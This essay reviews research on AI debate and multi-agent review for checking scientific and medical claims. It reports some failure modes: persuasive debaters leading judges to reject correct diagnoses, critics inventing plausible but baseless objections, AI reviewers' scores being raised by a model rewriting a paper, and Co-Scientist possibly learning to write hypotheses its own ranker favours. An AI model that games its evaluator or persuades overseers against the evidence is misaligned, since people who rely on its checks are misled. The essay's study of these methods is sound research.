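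The premise about the judge is too strong and should say only that a verdict can be no better than what the judge and the debaters can check between them. In the 2018 proposal, the judge also learns from what the opponent doesn't dispute, since an opponent who knew of a fault would gain by pointing it out. The judge can therefore reasonably accept an undisputed claim without checking it, but only if the opponent was able to find any fault in it. In the experiments with digits and stories, both debaters could see the whole picture or read the whole story. Two language models debating a clinical trial usually have only what the researchers published, and sometimes only what the models retain of it from training.

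The case for outside evidence is stronger for data than for conventions. Particle physicists claim a discovery only if the probability of getting a result at least that large by chance is no more than about one in 3.5 million, while many medical researchers accept one in 20. A good model can apply both rules without a reminder, but it cannot recall unpublished patient records or instrument logs.

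Most of the formats described so far have rules about turns and sides, such as the number of rounds, the word limits and the order of speakers, but not about sources. The experiments with hidden stories, one of debate's clearest successes, are a partial exception because a program checked the debaters' quotations.

### A drug trial debated under general rules

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a new heart drug keeps patients out of hospital. The only evidence is the summary of a trial in which 200 patients took the drug and 200 took a placebo. Over one year, 28 patients on the drug and 44 on the placebo went into hospital. The proposer answers that the drug cuts hospital admissions by 36%.

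The critic objects that 400 patients is a small sample and that older people might respond differently. The proposer replies that the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) and that the trial included people up to age 85. The critic then doubts that the effect lasts beyond a year. The proposer agrees that longer follow-up would be useful but says it would not change the first year's result. The judge accepts the claim because the proposer had a fair reply to every objection. Neither side said anything false about the trial, but several important questions never came up.

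| Question nobody asked | Where the answer is | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain is the 36%? | The patient counts in the summary | The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 59% reduction |
| Did the researchers name hospital admissions as the main outcome in advance? | The trial's public registration | No, it was one of eight secondary outcomes |
| What happened to patients who dropped out? | The full report and the patient records | 24 left the drug group and 9 left the placebo group, and the analysis assumed that none of them went into hospital |
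| Did the groups differ in anything besides the drug? | The trial protocol | Patients on the drug saw a nurse every month, and the others every three months |
| What result would show that the claim is wrong? | Nowhere, until somebody proposes one | No difference in a larger trial with equal nurse visits |

Any of these answers could change the verdict. If a drug has no effect and researchers test eight unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches *p* < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A single unrecorded admission among the 24 patients who left the drug group would widen the confidence interval to include no effect. The nurses might also have spotted worsening symptoms early, which would explain the difference without the drug.

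The gaps need different remedies. Anyone who has the patient counts can calculate the interval, so requiring debaters to give an error estimate would be enough. Someone has to retrieve the registration and the protocol, which is why some researchers have built debate systems with sources, tools or specialised roles. If nobody can obtain the patient records, the right verdict is that the question remains open, but a judge who must either accept or reject the claim cannot give that verdict.

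In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Hongmin Li (2026) uses "claim drift" to mean moving from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. In the example, the evidence supports the claim that fewer patients in the drug group had a recorded admission. The debate was about whether the drug reduces admissions by 36%, and neither side noticed the difference. Li proposes that every scientific output state both the claim the evidence supports and the next stronger claim it does not. This rule would be easy to add to a debate, but the paper offers a conceptual framework and does not test whether the rule makes conclusions more accurate.

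A good critic could have raised all five questions under the general rules, but the rules gave it no particular reason to. A critic that aims to persuade the judge may choose to object that the trial was small, which anyone can follow, over an objection about secondary outcomes, which needs a document and an explanation.

### What settles a dispute in different fields

How much this matters depends on whether a field can settle disputes by means other than argument. Hongmin Li compares AI research systems by the tests their outputs must pass, and we can compare fields the same way.

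| Field | What settles a dispute | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Software | Running tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Laboratory science | An experiment, then replication by another group | The effect occurs under those conditions | The mechanism, and whether the effect occurs elsewhere |
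| Medicine | Controlled trials, preferably several | The average effect in the patients studied | Effects in other patients, rare harms, and whether the benefit is worth the cost |

Mathematics may need little debate when a program can check the proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof had passed Lean, a program that checks every step. Nobody had to argue over the reasoning or trust the model that produced it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is far less work than grading the proof. Debate could still help with proofs that nobody has formalised,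 or with deciding whether a theorem is interesting.

In software, a debate is often an indirect way of choosing a test. Elasky and colleagues' critic persuaded the judge that a tree-building program was wrong by naming a case in which it failed. Running the program on that case would have settled the question without a judge. The critic was useful because it found that case, so a user who can run code should ask critics for failing inputs and run them.

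Empirical sciences have no such checker available on demand. A replication may take months and a clinical trial years, so a user who needs an answer this week has a strong reason to try debate. The user then relies on argument in the fields where the transcript contains the least of the evidence needed to settle the question. An experiment can also settle less than it seems to. Hongmin Li gives the example of a robotic laboratory that makes a target material. This result shows that the procedure worked under the stated conditions, but not that the material is new or useful.

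### Seven tests of scientific argument

Even when all the evidence is in the transcript, the models have to follow an argument about it. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, point out that researchers have evaluated debate among models mostly on mathematics, logic and short factual claims. Their paper tests models on seven skills that a scientific debate would require, using research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, but it does not include any debates.

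Four of the tasks involved labelling sentences. In the first three, the models had to find testable claims in grant abstracts, decide whether a sentence was evidence for or against a claim or irrelevant to it, and sort known evidence into supporting and refuting. In the fourth, stance detection, they had to say whether a sentence from an author's reply to a peer reviewer agreed with the reviewer, disputed the reviewer's point, or did neither, as when the author says thank you.

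| Task | OpenAI o3, accuracy | OpenAI o3, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | 96.0% | 92.0 | 93.5% | 91.0 |
| Finding evidence | 99.0% | 49.8 | 94.5% | 43.5 |
| Supporting or refuting | 86.0% | 86.5 | 86.5% | 87.0 |
| Stance of a reply | 49.5% | 53.3 | 32.5% | 38.9 |

The 99% for finding evidence is misleading, because 98% of the sentences in that data set are irrelevant. A model that always answered "irrelevant" would score almost as high, with an F1 score of about 33, so o3's 49.8 is only a moderate improvement. The stance scores are worse. Gemini was right about a third of the time, roughly as often as random guessing among the three labels would be. A judge who can't tell whether a debater has conceded a point or disputed it will misread the debate.

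Part of the low stance score may come from ambiguous labels, though, since it isn't obvious whether "we will add this experiment to the final version" counts as agreement. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained a model with 3 billion parameters on worked examples of these tasks, and it beat o3 on stance detection, though even their best model reached an F1 score of only about 65. They conclude that models need specific training in scientific argument and do not learn it from scale alone. But the small model was trained on the labels, so it may mainly have learned how the annotators used them.

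In the other three tasks, the models wrote rebuttals to reviewers, summaries of several reviews, and answers that combined passages from papers. A program scored each text by its similarity to one that a person had written. One such score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words the two texts share in the same order. On rebuttals, o3 scored 9.9 and a trained model with 1 billion parameters scored 20.5. The smaller model probably scored higher because it learned the style of conference rebuttals, not because it argues better. A sound rebuttal can use quite different words from the human-written one, and may even make a better point, so these scores are weak evidence for the claim that the models cannot construct new arguments.

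Both commercial models date from 2025 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the study is now more useful as a list of skills to test than as a measure of what models can do.

### Eight AI reviewers and the same omissions

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026), submitted on 3 December 2026, used newer models and a process much closer to scientific practice. Wei and colleagues gave 1,404 submissions from six machine-learning conferences to as many as eight models from different families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. The models went through the stages of conference review: separate reviews, the authors' rebuttal, a discussion and a final decision by an area chair. The conferences took place between 2021 and 2025, so Wei and colleagues could compare each stage with what human reviewers had written and decided.

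Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's came closest. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The eight reviews combined still left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

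The formula for the effective number of independent voters can be used to estimate how much correlation this implies. Eight reviewers are equivalent to 3.0 independent ones when the correlation between their errors is 0.24, and to 2.4 when it is 0.33. At those correlations, a hundred reviewers would be equivalent to only about four or three independent ones, respectively. The estimate is rough because it treats the human reviewers' errors as independent of one another, but it shows why adding more models of the same kind would not help much.

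Discussion did not correct the shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with the human ratings. In another experiment, nine models acted as area chairs, and all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Small models in consensus debates also became more unanimous without becoming more accurate.

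The comparison measures agreement with human reviewers, not whether a paper was sound. Conferences sometimes reject good papers, and some of the weaknesses that people raised may have been trivial or mistaken. The main count of omissions also leaves out problems that only the models found. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, experts rated individual review points and found that 82 to 86% of the points from three AI models were correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers. The AI points were somewhat more significant on average, scoring 1.5 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for those reviewers. The three models together covered most of the same parts of the papers as people did, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. This fits Wei and colleagues' result well and suggests that the models are competent reviewers that overlook many of the same things.

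Wei and colleagues found that the shared errors persisted through a rebuttal, a discussion and a judge. They also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Changing the participants or how they interact adds no new data about the research.

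A panel that reads only the text can also be manipulated through the text. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews for a large machine-learning conference and found the same excessive agreement among AI reviewers, within and across papers. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave it.

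### Whether the models or the format are at fault

These results may be due to the models being too weak. A stronger model might ask for the confidence interval and the trial registration without any special rules. The best evidence for this is *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). They took 124 draft papers and 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before submission, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write one review of each paper. In one version, the model had no web access and saw only the manuscript and the guidelines given to the human reviewers.

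A second model, GPT-5.5, ranked Claude's reviews above the human ones on every criterion, as did former journal editors who judged a sample without knowing who had written each review. Claude's reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. If a single model with general instructions can review this well across statistical, mathematical and qualitative research, the lack of field-specific rules may matter less than the argument implies.

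Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that models think alike, so GPT-5.5 may simply prefer another model's reviews, and that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. King and Worthington had anticipated the first objection. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style was influencing the judge, and they checked each review's claims against the manuscript. The objection about the editors still stands. King and Worthington also cite other comparisons with conflicting results. In a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while in another study two editors of a cardiology journal mostly preferred the AI reviews.

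None of this shows whether the reviewer found what was wrong with a paper. A review can be clear, accurate and useful and still miss the flaw that invalidates the result. Current models are still unreliable at finding such flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun et al., 2026), the four models tested caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws planted in published articles.

Stronger models may not remove shared omissions either. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The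 study predates the current models, but it gives no reason to expect that progress alone will make a critic and a judge make different mistakes.

The objection therefore defeats only part of the argument. A strong model can supply much of the structure that a general format leaves out, including the error estimate and the rival explanation in the drug example. But it cannot supply the number of patients who went into hospital after leaving the trial, and if the format doesn't require debaters to say where their figures come from, the debate will not reveal that this number is missing.

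### Questions that have no answer key

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, accept the finding that voting accounts for most of debate's gains on questions with known answers. They argue that the value of debate lies instead in "defeasible" questions, where a better argument could in principle overturn any position. Their examples include whether free will exists and whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations.

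Their system also shows that a debate format can include some of the elements that are missing according to the argument. Each model writes its position as a structured list of definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, opposing positions and uncertainties, and attaches predictions to every claim. The other models challenge particular items, and the defender must refute each challenge, concede it or defer. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rules for one side or calls the point unresolved. If the defender loses, it must weaken its position.

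Each item has a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. By default, the strength of the whole position is the average strength of its *n* claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). Three claims with an average strength of 0.8 give 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60. Adding a fourth claim of strength 0.7 lowers the average to 0.775 but raises the total to 0.775 × 4/5 = 0.62. The formula can therefore reward adding a weaker claim, which would be a bad incentive in a scientific dispute. The models also estimate the initial strengths themselves, and only the adjudicator's verdicts check those estimates.

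In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the winner depended on how the adjudicator scored the arguments. An empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated free will, with ten runs for each version. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored arguments by logic, or by logic and ethics together. The believer did better when it scored them by ethics alone, although the arguments were similar. All the participants were copies of o4-mini, so other models might behave differently. But if the adjudicator's values decide the winner, the user mostly learns from the verdict which values the adjudicator applied. The useful product would then be the record of assumptions and objections. Nobody has shown that this record is better than a list one model could write alone, and Giovannelli and Kent say that no existing benchmark measures this kind of debate.

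Many scientific disputes mix the two kinds of question. Whether the heart drug reduces admissions has a factual answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether a drop from 22 to 14 admissions per 100 patients justifies the side effects and the cost depends partly on what patients value. A user can separate the two questions before the debate begins, look for evidence on the first, and use debate to set out the considerations on the second.

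### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test these explanations against one another. It would use claims from trials whose results were later confirmed or overturned by replications or corrections. Each case would have been resolved after the models were trained, so that they could not remember the outcome. The models would debate each claim under general rules, and again under rules that require sources, error estimates, rival explanations and a test that could refute the claim. Both versions would run on matched budgets, with and without the underlying documents, and with older and newer models. The researchers would score the verdicts against the later outcomes instead of human reviews.

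| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The format lacks the necessary requirements | The extra rules improve verdicts for old and new models alike, even without the documents |
| The debaters lack information | The extra rules help little until the models can read the documents |
| The models are too weak | New models do as well under general rules as under the extra ones |
| The requirements matter, but debate does not | One model with the same rules and documents does as well as the debate |

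The last comparison is easy to forget, but if a domain-specific debate beats a general one, the gain may come from a checklist that a single reviewer could have followed. Elasky and colleagues' results give reason for caution, since about half of one large gain from debate disappeared when they changed the judge's instructions.

More than one explanation could be right, and the answer probably varies by field. For clinical and laboratory claims, missing information is the hardest to dismiss so far, because better reasoning cannot recover a measurement that nobody supplied. Extra rules could plausibly help, but this is largely untested, and the case for them keeps weakening as models improve.

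Contestable questions have no later outcome to score against, so they need another kind of test. Researchers could ask experts with opposing views whether a debate's record represents their position fairly and contains considerations they had missed, then ask the same about a list of arguments from one model. They could also repeat each debate with several adjudicators. A conclusion that stays the same when the adjudicator's values change would deserve more weight than one that reverses, as the verdict on free will did.

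## Adding sources, tools and specialised roles in medicine and research

In the heart-drug example, the debaters needed the trial report to find out how many patients had dropped out, and better arguments could not have replaced it. Several research groups have therefore given debating models access to outside resources, such as a medical reference site or a tool that examines X-rays. Others have only given the models professional roles, which may change what they argue about but gives them no new information to check their claims against.

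When such a system beats a single model, the improvement may come from the added evidence rather than the debate. The clearest test would be to give one model the same sources, tools and amount of computation. The main published comparisons for the medical systems below and for Google's Co-Scientist do not include this test, although some come close enough to be informative.

### Medical roles without new evidence

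*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) compared four arrangements of GPT-5.1 on 302 rare disease cases. Each case gave the patient's history, examination findings and first test results, and the model had to name the disease.

In the simplest arrangement, the model gave a diagnosis in one call, with no intermediate reasoning. In the hierarchical one, a "resident" listed three possible diagnoses, a "senior resident" cut the list to two, and an "attending physician" chose between them. In the collaborative one, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist answered separately, and a chairman read their opinions along with the case. In the adversarial one, a proposer gave a diagnosis, a critic had to find evidence against it, the proposer replied, and a judge decided.

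| Arrangement | Model calls | Diagnostic score | Right diagnosis mentioned at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 48.5% | not measured |
| Hierarchical | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Collaborative | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-5.1 graded the answers, giving full credit for the right disease and half credit for a closely related one. The hierarchical arrangement beat a single model by the equivalent of about four and a half cases out of 302, and it took three times as many calls. Almasoud did not test a vote among three or four independent answers, so this small gain is weak evidence that the roles help. In the collaborative arrangement, the specialists never read one another's opinions, so it isn't really a discussion.

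In at least 50 of the 302 cases in the adversarial debate, a debater named the right disease but the judge did not choose it. Accuracy fell most on the easiest cases. On allergic diseases, a single model scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4. Almasoud's reading of the transcripts suggests that the critic raised plausible but irrelevant doubts about correct diagnoses. When the critic had the right answer, the proposer often persuaded the judge to reject it.

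Unlike Elasky and colleagues' critic, this one was told to object however strong the diagnosis was, so its objections were not evidence of an error. The judge may also not have seen the patient's case, since the published protocol gives it the proposal, the criticism and the reply but does not list the case among its inputs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against requiring a critic to object, but weaker evidence about debate with a critic that is free to agree.

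Almasoud also points to respiratory diseases, where the collaborative arrangement scored 5.0 out of 10 and a single model scored 1.4. But the 302 cases are split across 33 categories, about nine in each, so some large differences will appear by chance.

### Agreement for different reasons

Three doctors might all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One thinks it stimulates the heart directly, another that it blocks the nerve signal that slows the heart, and the third that it stops the breakdown of a chemical messenger. Only the second is right, but a vote on the treatment would hide their disagreement. Wang and Yang (2026) use this example in *The Consistency Illusion* to introduce a measure of whether models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons.

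Their measure, CARA, splits each model's explanation into steps and matches every step with the closest step in another model's explanation. One program estimates the probability that the two steps contradict each other. If that probability is above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, the pair's score is the similarity in meaning between the steps, calculated by a second program. CARA averages these scores over the models that chose the winning answer.

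Wang and Yang tested debate between three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on about 500 questions from each of two medical tests, MedQA and the harder MedThink-Bench. They compared independent answers with one round of ordinary consensus debate and with a "grounded" debate, in which each copy had to name a medical fact behind every claim and say whether it agreed with the others' claims.

| | Independent answers | Ordinary debate | Grounded debate |
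|---|---|---|---|
| Matched steps that contradict, MedQA | 10.8% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Matched steps that contradict, MedThink-Bench | 16.1% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| Similarity of reasoning, MedQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of reasoning, MedThink-Bench | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy of the vote, MedQA | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy of the vote, MedThink-Bench | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |

Ordinary debate removed most of the visible contradictions, but it made the explanations slightly less alike and did not make the answers more accurate. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. On MedThink-Bench, explanations from debate covered 80.2% of the points that medical experts considered necessary, compared with 88.8% for independent answers.

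The fall in contradictions is less certain than it looks because CARA leaves out questions on which no two copies agreed. These made up 15% of the MedQA questions after debate, up from 0.4% before it, and are probably the harder ones. Counting them all as fully contradictory would raise the MedQA rate after debate to 18.2%, which is higher than for independent answers. It is also unclear how Wang and Yang treated these questions when calculating accuracy.

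Cases like the atropine example seem to be rare. For each test, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers whose explanations were least similar. After ordinary debate, the copies relied on conflicting facts in only two of the MedQA cases and one of the MedThink-Bench cases. More often, they gave different but compatible reasons or different amounts of detail. In 11 MedQA cases and 15 MedThink-Bench cases, a copy adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning. These cases are the most worrying for a user, because a vote still counts that copy's answer as support.

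Grounded debate eliminated the empty endorsements. Among the 50 least similar cases, it also revealed more conflicting facts, 12 on MedQA and 15 on MedThink-Bench. But the copies recalled these facts from training rather than looking them up. Although the explanations became much more alike, the vote did not become more accurate, and its small drops in accuracy were not statistically significant. The format is still useful to someone who intends to check the named facts, and it lengthens the output by only about 9%.

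### Looking up medical sources

A system that retrieves documents can check a claim against them, not just against another model's memory. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for wrong medical terms in clinical notes, such as "methotrexate" (a drug for cancer and immune diseases) where the doctor meant "metformin" (a drug for diabetes), an error that a spelling checker would miss because both words are spelled correctly.

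BLUEmed first turns the note into three to five search queries. One model then receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website, and another receives passages from WebMD, a health information site. Each model outputs whether the note contains an error and, if so, the wrong term and its replacement. If their answers differ, each writes a reply to the other's argument. A judge receives this exchange and further passages from both sites, but not the note itself. Finally, fixed rules overturn some of the verdicts that the note contains an error, for example when neither model has named both a wrong term and its replacement.

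You et al. used 597 notes from the MEDEC test. Medical experts had inserted errors into 311 of them. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when its instructions included a few worked examples. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Faulty notes caught | Correct notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 57.3% | 28% | 11% |
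| One model with WebMD passages | 59.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Debate without sources | 55.9% | 80% | 70% |
| BLUEmed | 69.1% | 64% | 25% |

Debate without sources was barely more accurate than flagging every note, which would be right 52% of the time. The debaters reported errors in most notes, whether or not the notes contained any. Adding the sources and the rules removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the correct flags.

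BLUEmed's fixed rules could account for much of the gain that You and colleagues credit to combining sources with debate. Nobody gave a single model both websites, the same rules and the four to six model calls that BLUEmed uses for each note. Without worked examples, a single model with one source caught 58 to 62% of the faulty notes, about the same as BLUEmed's 62%, but it also flagged 41 to 47% of the correct notes, compared with 26% for BLUEmed. Nearly all of BLUEmed's advantage in that comparison therefore came from avoiding false alarms, which is what most of the rules do. You and colleagues did not test the system without its rules, and they list finer ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) as future work.

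BLUEmed's accuracy also depends heavily on the model. It was 61.5% with the newer GPT-5.2, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 69.2% without worked examples and 53.9% with them. A hospital could not assume that a better model would improve the system. BLUEmed costs only about four cents per note, but it misses more than a third of the errors.

In most debates, the designers give the participants the same information and hope that they will reason differently. BLUEmed's two debaters instead read different sources, so each may know something the other doesn't. Giving both debaters passages from the same site would show how much the difference in sources matters.

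### A critic that can examine the image

In *Dialectic-Med*, Lu and Su (2026) come closest to measuring the effects of argument and tool separately. Their system answers questions about medical images. A proposer suggests a diagnosis, and an opponent describes what the image would show if the diagnosis were wrong, which for pneumonia might be clear lungs. A small model trained on medical images compares this description with every region of the image and marks the best matches.

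The opponent bases its objection on the marked regions. If the match is too weak, the debate ends and the diagnosis stands. Otherwise, a mediator assesses the objection and the proposer revises its diagnosis, for up to three turns. In one example, the proposer diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray and described lung patches that were not there. The tool marked a raised left diaphragm, which suggests that part of the lung has lost volume. The proposer then correctly changed its diagnosis to a partly collapsed lung.

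The tool's formula makes the scores of all the regions in an image add up to 1, so a high score means only that one region matches the description better than the others do. The feature may be absent, and the opponent still has to look at the marked region and interpret it correctly.

Lu and Su removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-4o throughout. The first column shows results for MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions that they filtered for difficult diagnoses, and the second shows results for VQA-RAD, a set of general radiology questions.

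| Set-up | Chest X-rays | General radiology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, as reported in the ablation | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| One model, as reported in the main comparison | 65.0% | 74.3% |
| Debate in text only | 63.2% | 69.3% |
| Full system without the opponent | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Full system | 72.5% | 78.2% |

In the ablation, text debate raised accuracy on chest X-rays by 2.7 points, and the image tool raised it by another 9.3. By these figures, debate would account for a little over a fifth of the total gain. The split is almost the same for general radiology.

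Even that may overstate the benefit of argument. The paper gives two scores for GPT-4o working alone, and its main text does not explain why they differ. Against the higher score, text-only debate lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on chest X-rays and by 5.0 on general radiology. Removing the opponent also worked better than keeping one that could not use the tool. Lu and Su suggest that, without the tool, the models invent plausible objections that the image does not support. This is consistent with the false alarms in BLUEmed's debates without sources.

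The tool's 9.3-point gain was measured within a debate. Lu and Su's main comparisons do not show whether the debate was necessary, because they do not include a single model that writes the same descriptions, looks at the marked regions and reconsiders its own diagnosis. The full system also used about 3,800 tokens per question, compared with 1,000 for one model, and Lu and Su do not compare it with a vote among four independent answers, which would use about as many tokens.

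Stronger models still benefited, with GPT-5.1 improving from 68.1% alone to 76.3% with the full system on chest X-rays, and from 76.4% to 80.5% on general radiology. With GPT-4o, the share of sentences containing an invented finding fell from 18.4% to 10.7%, and three radiologists rated the explanations as more faithful to the images. A tool that directs a model's attention to part of the image looks worthwhile for a task like this, but it is still unknown whether an opposing model has to be the one to use the tool.

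### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist has the most ambitious set of additions, including literature search, scientific databases and, at the end, laboratory experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it in *Nature*. A scientist states a research goal, and the system proposes hypotheses and ranks them. The published tests used copies of Gemini 2.0 in different roles:

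1. One role searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion among experts.
2. A reviewer discards weak hypotheses, searches for earlier work on the rest, and breaks each one into assumptions that it checks separately.
3. A ranking role compares the hypotheses in pairs. The leading ones go through a debate of several turns, and the others get a single comparison.
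4. Another role combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The new versions have to compete with the old ones.
5. A final role collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other roles' instructions for the next cycle.

Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, which rises when the hypothesis wins a comparison and falls when it loses. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) adds that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, with the help of databases of chemical compounds and proteins.

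Search helped the reviewer judge novelty much more than correctness. When the reviewer assessed ideas that other scientists had already published, it gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without search and 2.38 with it. A model can't reliably tell from memory whether an idea is new, but a search can find the earlier paper. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, search raised the reviewer's score for separating right answers from wrong ones only from 0.643 to 0.651, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

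### Whether a higher rating means a better hypothesis

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily the longer the system ran. On 15 harder goals, they overtook the ratings of hypotheses from other models and from the experts who had set the goals. But the ratings depend on which hypotheses Gemini chose in the comparisons, and Gottweis and colleagues state that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

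The rating could rise without the hypotheses getting closer to the truth. Criticisms from the debates feed back into the instructions for writing new hypotheses, so the system may partly learn to produce ones that the ranking role rates highly. Gould and colleagues saw this kind of failure with programming problems. Nobody has shown that it happens in Co-Scientist, but a rising rating does not rule it out.

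Experts provide a more independent check. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ordering would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. They also rated novelty and impact, but could not tell whether the hypotheses were correct.

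The systems did not use equal amounts of computation either. Gottweis and colleagues note that two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, performed competitively with far less. The main comparisons do not include either model with both Co-Scientist's search tools and an equal amount of computation.

The paper tests one aspect of the debate step. Asking the ranking role to simulate a scientific debate, instead of just comparing two hypotheses, improved the ranking of good hypotheses and made the result depend less on which one was presented first. The main text gives no figures for this improvement. The test also concerns how to instruct one model to make a comparison, not debate between separate models.

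### What the laboratory tests show

Laboratory tests are a much stronger check than any rating, because persuasive writing does not affect their results. Collaborators of Gottweis and colleagues tested drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and looked for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver.

| Test | Candidates tested | Candidates that worked |
|---|---|---|
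| Leukaemia drugs, first selection | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence for this use | 3 | 1 |
| Drug targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

For the leukaemia drugs, "worked" means that the drug reduced the survival of cancer cells in a dish. KIRA6, the one success among the new candidates, halved the survival of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. It took 180 nanomolar to do the same to non-cancerous control cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that harmed them would also have harmed the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues stress that such tests come long before any evidence that a drug helps patients.

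In a fourth test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread among many species of bacteria. They had found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA travels in particles that can use the tails of different viruses. This is the best evidence that a high rating can pick out a correct hypothesis, but it comes from a single question, chosen by people who knew the answer.

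The experiments show that Co-Scientist can suggest ideas worth testing in a laboratory, but they provide very little evidence about the value of its debates. Oncologists chose the first five leukaemia drugs from a list of 30 top-ranked candidates, so the successes reflect their judgement as well as the system's ranking. Three of the five drugs succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. More importantly, nobody tested the low-rated hypotheses, so the experiments can't show whether highly ranked ones succeed more often.

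A laboratory could check whether the ratings predict experimental results by testing equal numbers of high-rated and low-rated hypotheses, with the ratings hidden from the experimenters. To measure the effect of the debates themselves, it would also need to test hypotheses from a run in which one model with the same search tools and budget scored each idea without debate. That would take dozens of experiments instead of eleven, which is affordable for drugs tested on cells in a dish but not for clinical trials.

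## Testing a debate set-up in a new field before relying on it

Most users can test a checker on finished work whose errors they already know, though few can run dozens of laboratory experiments to test it. The work should come from the user's own field, because a checker's results in one field are a poor guide to its results in another. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had the model o3-mini check several kinds of answers. It wrongly rejected 44.5% of the sound solutions to graduate-level science questions, 3.5% of the sound programs and none of the sound answers to medical questions.

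A test of a debate set-up has five steps:

1. Collect about 100 pieces of work with known errors, and a matching sound version of each.
2. Measure the judge and the critic separately. Show each of them one piece of work at a time, and record how many flawed pieces it catches and how many sound ones it rejects.
3. Run the debate on the same items, with the models, instructions and documents planned for real use.
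4. Run the cheaper checks on a matched budget: the judge alone, one written critique, and a vote among several separate verdicts from the critic.
5. Sort each method's mistakes by type of flaw, and read the transcripts.

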